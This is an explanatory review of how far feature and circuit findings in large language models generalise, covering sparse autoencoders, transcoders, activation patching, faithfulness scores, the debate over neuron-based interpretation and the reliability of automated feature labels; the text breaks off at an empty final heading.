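# How far feature and circuit findings in large language models generalise

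## What features and circuits are, and what it means for a finding to generalise

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. Their explanations of large language models mostly describe features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as Polish surnames. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence.

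Nearly all feature and circuit findings start from a study of one model, often at one layer, with one set of prompts. Showing that a finding also holds for other models, layers or prompts requires separate evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, hundreds or thousands of numbers long, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, in two steps:

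x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head moves information between positions by reading the stream at one token and writing to it at another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the stream's size. Each number in the longer list is a neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token.

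Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A feature found at layer 7 may therefore still be present at layer 9. The stream also has no natural axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so a single coordinate has no particular meaning. By contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which made neurons the obvious first place to look for concepts.

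### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that is active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Polysemanticity makes connections even harder to interpret than single neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links between concepts.

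The best-known explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many at almost right angles. A network could give each concept its own almost-perpendicular direction and so store more concepts than it has neurons. However, activating one concept would then slightly activate others, which is called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and the nonlinear function can filter out the faint noise. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the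 features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by arranging them in pairs that point in opposite directions.

Those results came from toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron is on for just one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition.

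### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, one has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as follows, with h for the activation vector:

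encode: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

decode: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

Each entry of the vector z gives one feature's strength on the current token, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises too much activation at once, and α sets the balance between them. Dictionaries usually have many more features than the space they describe has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and studied one of 4,096 in detail.

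Suppose, for example, that activations have two dimensions and a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.5 each, σ turns negative numbers into zero, and the decoder has no bias. For h = (2, 0.5), the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −2.1 before applying σ, so z = (1.5, 0, 0) and the decoder returns ĥ = (1.5, 0). The reconstruction error is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared length is 0.5. If the sparsity term is the sum of z and α is 1, the total loss is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Setting z = (2, 0.5, 0) would reconstruct h perfectly, but the total loss would be 2.5. The sparsity penalty therefore favours losing a little of the activation, and real SAEs lose some too.

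The features in z come without labels, so researchers or another language model describe each one by looking at the text on which it is active. This description is a hypothesis about the feature.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, x, so the first term of its loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) state in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the training target is the only difference between the two. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each, at one layer of Pythia-410M, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

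The difference between SAEs and transcoders matters for generalisation. An SAE describes the activity before and after an MLP layer but does not replace the layer's computation, so the link between an earlier feature and a later one can differ on every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's strength, which depends on the text, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for all text.

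A standard transcoder covers one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict contributions to the MLP outputs of all later layers (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Researchers replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders to build replacement models, then use those models to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. Researchers again dispute whether learned features were needed in the first place. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively just neurons.

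### Circuits, ablation and patching

One can draw a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the paths by which one component affects another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers think produces a behaviour. *Zoom In* used features as the nodes, while much of the later work on language models uses whole attention heads and MLP layers.

The standard example, which *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses, among others, is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and traced it in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away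 from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The measure of success is the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution and see how the model's output changes. A crude method is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name appears in a given position but removes the information about which name it is.

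Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces an activation with one from a particular second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the apple sentence goes like this:

1. Choose a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is now "John".
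2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of one head.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
4. Record how far the logit difference moves towards "John", and repeat for the other heads.

A large move means that the original behaviour needed that head's output. One can also patch the other way, from the original prompt into the corrupted one, to see which outputs are enough to restore "Mary". The two directions can give different results, because restoring one head changes nothing if the job needs two, and corrupting one head changes nothing if another can do the job alone. For example, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

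Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the giver, as above, picks out components that track who receives the apple but misses those that detect that a name should come next, because a name comes next in both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result does not show how the model behaves on other prompts.

### The faithfulness score

For a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour is left. Rai and colleagues and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the same formula:

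faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, m(G) is its value for the full model, m(C) is its value when only the circuit is intact, and m(empty) is its value when every component is ablated. If m(G) is 3.5, m(C) is 2.9 and m(empty) is 0.5, then faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The score can rise above 1 or fall below 0. Some components of a model make the right answer less likely, as Wang and colleagues found with certain heads in GPT-2 small. A circuit that leaves these out can do better than the full model. For example, m(C) = 4.1 gives a score of 1.2. The score is negative when a circuit does worse than no circuit at all. Rai and colleagues took the circuit that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, uses for addition, tested it on questions about which object is in which box, and got −0.17.

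Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. Wang and colleagues' circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. They divide the circuit's performance by the model's without first subtracting the empty circuit's performance from both. On the invented numbers above, that method would give 0.83 instead of 0.8. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed seven circuit studies and found that no two ablated in quite the same way, and that small changes in the ablation often changed the score considerably. Scores also depend on circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues score a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them.

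### Five senses of "generalise"

A claim that a feature or circuit generalises can mean at least five things.

| The finding generalises to | What changes | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| new data | the text or prompts, within the same task | the description or the faithfulness score holds up |
| a retrained dictionary | the SAE's random starting point (its seed) | a feature with nearly the same direction reappears |
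| other layers | the place in the model | the same feature is present earlier or later |
| other tasks | the behaviour under study | the same units do the same work there |
| other models | the model itself | a counterpart with the same function exists |

Retraining the dictionary does not change the language model, but training the language model again from a new seed produces a different model, so that case belongs in the last row. The second row does not apply to a circuit made of attention heads, because such a circuit involves no dictionary.

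It is hard to define what makes a component in one model "the same" as a component in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. He proposes that the two components must at least have the same function, wherever they are located in each model.

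In a hypothetical example, researchers use an SAE to find a feature at layer 7 of a small model. The passages that activate it most strongly all come from news stories, and the researchers label it "second mention of a person's name". They try it on novels and court transcripts, and it is active on repeated names there too. When they retrain the SAE with a new seed, two features replace it, one for repeated first names and another for repeated surnames. An SAE for layer 8 has a close match to the original feature, but an SAE for layer 11 does not. Ablating the original feature lowers the logit difference on the apple sentence but has no effect when the model must choose a pronoun. Another company's model has a feature that is active on almost the same words.

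This feature generalises to new data and to another model, but not to a retrained dictionary or the second task, and the result across layers is mixed. The evidence supports the claim that both models represent repeated names. It does not support treating this direction as the model's own unit for them, or expecting it to matter wherever names recur. These senses of generalisation also cannot be ranked from easy to hard. Generalising to another model is not necessarily harder than generalising to a new seed, because the tests differ. Researchers can compare directions between two dictionaries of one model, but two models have different activation spaces, so the match here was in the words that activate the feature.

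### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that findings will carry over predates most of these tools. In 2020, *Zoom In* claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim, called the universality hypothesis, covers generalisation to other models and to other tasks, two of the five senses.

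Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims speculative and called their evidence for the third anecdotal. That evidence came entirely from four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), in which they had seen neurons that detect curves and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Earlier work had found correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues objected that such neurons can still be different features. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same pictures. They wrote that better evidence would show the same features in many models, connected by the same pattern of weights.

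"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that circuits research could survive if the universality hypothesis proved false, though it would look different. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

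## Choosing the unit: learned features or the model's own neurons

Before testing whether a finding holds elsewhere, a researcher has to choose between tracking a feature from a learned dictionary and tracking one of the model's own neurons. The choice determines which later tests the finding can fail. Retraining the dictionary may make a learned feature vanish, and the dictionary always leaves some reconstruction error. Neurons avoid both problems because they are part of the model, and together the neurons of an MLP layer account for everything the layer writes. But a neuron may mix several concepts, and a description that covers only one of them will fail on text that involves another.

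For several years, most interpretability researchers considered mixing the worse problem. In 2026, several groups argued that it is much rarer than it had seemed.

### Why researchers turned to learned features

Two results from 2023 made individual neurons look very hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had neurons from their one-layer model rated on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of neurons in GPT-2. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

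In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for learned features. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used them to build replacement models. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, so it is practical to graph their interactions and prune the graph to its important parts. For comparison, they also used the model's own neurons, setting every activation below a threshold to zero. Strong activations tend to be easier to interpret than weak ones, so a higher threshold leaves more interpretable neurons but discards more of what the layer computes. The transcoder features beat the thresholded neurons on both interpretability and reconstruction.

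The replacement models were still far from exact. The largest one for the 18-layer model matched the original's top next-token prediction on 50% of prompts, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Training a cross-layer transcoder also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues think the clearer circuits are worth it, but they add that building the same kind of graph from MLP neurons could still be informative.

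### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that Ameisen and colleagues never reported an experiment that traced a circuit with every neuron running and only then picked out the neurons that mattered. Thresholding damages the model before the analysis starts.

To follow their argument, it helps to see what a neuron computes in a current model. Most recent MLP layers are gated, which means that each neuron reads the residual stream twice and multiplies the results:

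a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

layer output = sum over all neurons of a × w

Here x is the layer's input, and g, u and w are each neuron's learned vectors. SiLU returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative, so g · x acts as a gate. If g · x = 3 and u · x = −2, the activation a is about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7w to the stream. If g · x = −3 instead, a is only about 0.3.

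Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neuron circuits had looked so large. The first is that earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the layer's output as "neurons". The output's axes are as arbitrary as the residual stream's, unlike the axes of the activations a. Switching from outputs to activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other reason is the method of scoring each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the original, and averages the gradient of the logit difference along the way. It is slow, and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the σ(z) part of SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) at their values on the given prompt. One backward pass then gives every neuron's score.

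They tested both changes on Llama 3.1 8B with unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next word should be "like", not "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 more to test it. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness but ablates the circuit and leaves everything else intact, so the ideal score is 0. SAE features from a public set of dictionaries did about equally well at that size. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

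This does not contradict the 2025 comparison, in which Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs rather than with cross-layer transcoders. They also measured how few units control one grammatical choice, not how well the units rebuild a layer. A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons have only one function, since a neuron that helps with verb agreement could do something unrelated on other text.

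Arora and colleagues' second experiment bears more directly on what the neurons mean. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had already traced this behaviour in a different model with cross-layer transcoders, and had found groups of features such as "Texas" and "say a capital". On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons. The 23 they chose for their especially meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups. Scaling each group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except the one for the concept of a state. On most of the 50 questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron flipped the top answer from the capital to the state.

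The match with the transcoder results is striking, but Arora and colleagues picked the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups the earlier study had found. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that networks are already clean

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went much further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which supplied much of that evidence. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

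Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in *Zoom In*, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for particular cars. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* had also presented a circuit that seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination.

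For language models, the main estimate comes from Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. A neuron whose two poles do unrelated things would therefore count as two poles with one main job each. If the poles with one main job were spread at random, only 81% of neurons would have two of them.

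"One main job" is also a lenient standard, because it allows a neuron to have related secondary responses. Cammarata attributes these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. This explanation makes the mix of responses look less arbitrary, but someone who knew only the label "iy" would not predict that the neuron responds to "do it yourself".

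Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and the essay includes it mainly because early readers wanted a figure. In smaller sets that Cammarata checked more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. The 90% is not comparable to OpenAI's 1.7%, because OpenAI's measure required a short explanation to account for most of the variance in a neuron's activity, while the audits assessed whether a neuron's functions were related.

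Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream may still have superposition. An MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the vectors its neurons write to the stream cannot all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has a single function. Researchers who want to read concepts from the stream itself may therefore still need an SAE or a similar method.

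### Grouping a neuron's firings by what they do

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. Cammarata is a co-author, so the two works are not independent. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

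To test how much weak activations matter, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero in each pass through the model. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Ameisen and colleagues had found strong activations easier to interpret. If weak ones also have little effect, researchers can ignore most of the activity that made neurons look incoherent.

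Tigges and colleagues then changed what counts as a neuron's meaning. The usual approach is to collect the passages that activate a neuron and ask whether they have a common theme. They instead looked at the small circuit around the neuron on each occasion:

1. Trace which earlier neurons drove the activation.
2. Trace which later neurons used the result.
3. Put occasions with similar circuits into one group, called a mode.

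Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one with a far greater effect on the model than the others. Some had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. A method that sorts activity into groups could find tidy groups almost anywhere, so they also included a set of random directions as a baseline. Neurons deserve special status only if their groups are cleaner than those found for random directions.

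Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token where it was strongly active. Putting the simulated values into the model in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
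- Agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest to pass. Few random passages mention Colorado, so a judge could do well even if the description said only "US states". The second is more demanding because the timing and strength of the activity must also be right, although it leaves out the weak activations. The third is the most relevant to generalisation because it shows that a description can lead to strong activations on text nobody had collected beforehand.

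### Judging a neuron by what it writes

A neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector w. Its activation, which depends on the text, sets the size and sign of that multiple. A neuron can therefore respond to many unrelated inputs, but its contributions differ only in size and sign.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when the model retrieves the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it retrieves the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but its output has the single function of making "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Arora and colleagues labelled their neurons using the same collection of descriptions,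 so some of those labels may also miss what a neuron contributes.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To read the neurons' vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here recording how a small change in a model's intermediate activity would affect its later activity. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions, which lets researchers translate a direction inside the model into the words it promotes. Shone and Dunlap also checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off and observing the model's output.

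The 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt the average. They also report that an improved version of the lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. If the original lens overlooks a second concept in a vector, a count based on it will be too low.

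The figure is also narrower than Cammarata's question, because it measures only what a neuron adds at one moment and not how many kinds of text activate the neuron. A researcher who wants to explain why the model said "John" needs to know what the neuron writes, which carries over to new text because the vector is part of the weights. Predicting when the model will say "John" requires knowing the neuron's triggers, and any list of triggers comes from the text that someone happened to examine. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, combine the two views by treating a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and they select neurons on both criteria to detect harmful text.

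### Replies to the case for neurons

The pruning result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each model must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number that had to stay went up:

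| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts are far larger than the hundred or so features per token in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement models, although those models reproduced the original much less accurately. They are consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, which only had to account for one choice between two verb forms. A neuron circuit for a single behaviour can therefore be small, but a full account of what a large model does on one token would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every one were easy to interpret.

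inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure leaves something out. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in their test, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, so the result is weaker but still stands.

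Another objection is that neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective only because the router has already sorted the text, since each expert's neurons receive only the tokens routed to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The post does not apply the check to the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The objection also doesn't affect Cammarata's 90% estimate, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

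Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), questions the text used for all these measurements. It argues that explaining familiar documents is of little use if interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The post asks what the Goodfire dataset contained and proposes harder material: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, rare tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A neuron might play one role in ordinary prose and another in a jailbreak. The same doubt applies to learned features, because their descriptions also come from the text researchers collected.

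## Scoring a feature's description, on familiar text and on new domains

A feature's description amounts to a prediction about which text will activate the feature. Researchers can test that prediction on text that wasn't used to write the description, and most published scores come from such tests. However, the scores depend heavily on the text chosen.

### How researchers produce and score labels

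An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions, which they call labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used open-source procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
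2. For one feature, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens.
3. Show the excerpts to a language model, the explainer, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
4. Give the description and a new set of excerpts to another model, the scorer, and ask it to predict the feature's activity.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The fourth step has several versions. In detection scoring, the scorer reads an excerpt and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Gerasimov and colleagues define the detection score as the share of held-out excerpts the scorer gets right. If half the excerpts are active, guessing gives 0.5. Other papers report the AUC, the probability that the scorer rates a random active excerpt above a random inactive one, where chance is also 0.5. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the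 scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real strengths, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automated scores therefore roughly match human judgement, but not closely enough to settle whether a particular description is right.

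A feature can get a label only if it is active somewhere in the text used in the first step. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens of web text. That share fell to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

The choice of excerpts in the second step affects how broad the label is. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it tended to write specific labels that fitted those excerpts but missed many with weaker activations. When they sampled evenly from strong to weak, the labels covered more of the feature's activity but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

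### How a wrong label can score well

Suppose a feature is active on the names of French cities, most strongly on "Paris". An explainer given only the strongest excerpts would label it "the word Paris", which is too narrow, while one given a wider range would label it "place names", which is too broad.

Each test below uses 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts. All of the strongest active excerpts mention Paris, but only 40 do when the active excerpts are sampled across the full range of activation strengths. Of the random inactive excerpts, 10 mention a place and none mentions Paris.

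| Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts | Score of "the word Paris" | Score of "place names" |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest only | random | (100 + 100) / 200 = 1.00 | (100 + 90) / 200 = 0.95 |
| full range | random | (40 + 100) / 200 = 0.70 | (100 + 90) / 200 = 0.95 |
| full range | all mention places outside France | (40 + 100) / 200 = 0.70 | (100 + 0) / 200 = 0.50 |

Testing on weaker activations shows that the narrow label is too narrow, but the broad label still scores 0.95 unless the inactive excerpts include near misses. That score is also a poor measure of how well the label works on ordinary text, where active excerpts are rare. If the feature is active in 1 in 1,000 excerpts, a sample of 100,000 would contain 100 active excerpts and 9,990 inactive ones that mention a place, so only about 1% of the excerpts that fit the label would activate the feature. Real features are often even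 rarer. Paulo and colleagues put the share of active contexts below 0.01%.

Simulation scoring doesn't solve the problem, because wrong labels can also score well. For example, a feature for French cities might have activation strengths of 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 and 6 on the words "The train from Lyon to Paris". A scorer given the label "the word Paris" might predict 10 for the last word and 0 for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.88 even though it missed Lyon. Given the correct label, "French cities", it might predict 10 for both cities and get 0.93. The broader label "place names" would lead to the same predictions and the same 0.93.

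Some newer tests deliberately include near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a protocol that includes, for each feature, up to 50 excerpts where that feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active. The protocol takes the excerpts for writing labels and those for testing them from separate articles, and two language models from different companies each test the labels the other wrote.

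### Typical scores and how stable they are

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled every feature of SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They tested each label on 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts. The mean detection score was 0.72, meaning that judgments based on the labels were wrong on 28% of excerpts on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, and another quarter scored above 0.80. One label that described percent signs after numbers scored 0.95, while "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

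The figures from 2026 are no higher. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) labelled features from layer 8 of the same model and tested them on four collections of text: a general mix called the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Across the collections, mean detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 and mean simulation scores from 0.567 to 0.705. The detection score here is an AUC, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.72.

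They mainly wanted to know whether a single feature keeps its score when the test is repeated. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if differences between features persist and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. When they only reworded the labels, the correlation was above 0.8 for both detection and simulation. When they kept the text collection but drew a new random set of excerpts, it fell to 0.18 for detection and about −0.02 for simulation. The ten best features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in the next. An average over hundreds of features can therefore be fairly steady even though the score of any one feature depends mostly on which excerpts are drawn, which is a problem for circuit studies and steering experiments because they rely on particular features.

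A change in score between text collections is harder to interpret. A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code may be specialised. But van der Ben and colleagues also saw large changes between the Pile and the web pages. Both are general text, so specialisation is unlikely to explain those changes.

A feature can also score low despite having a clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple theme, and its detection score was 0.6. As with the neuron that promotes "John", a label based on what the feature does to the output would have been more useful.

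### High scores without a good label or a trained model

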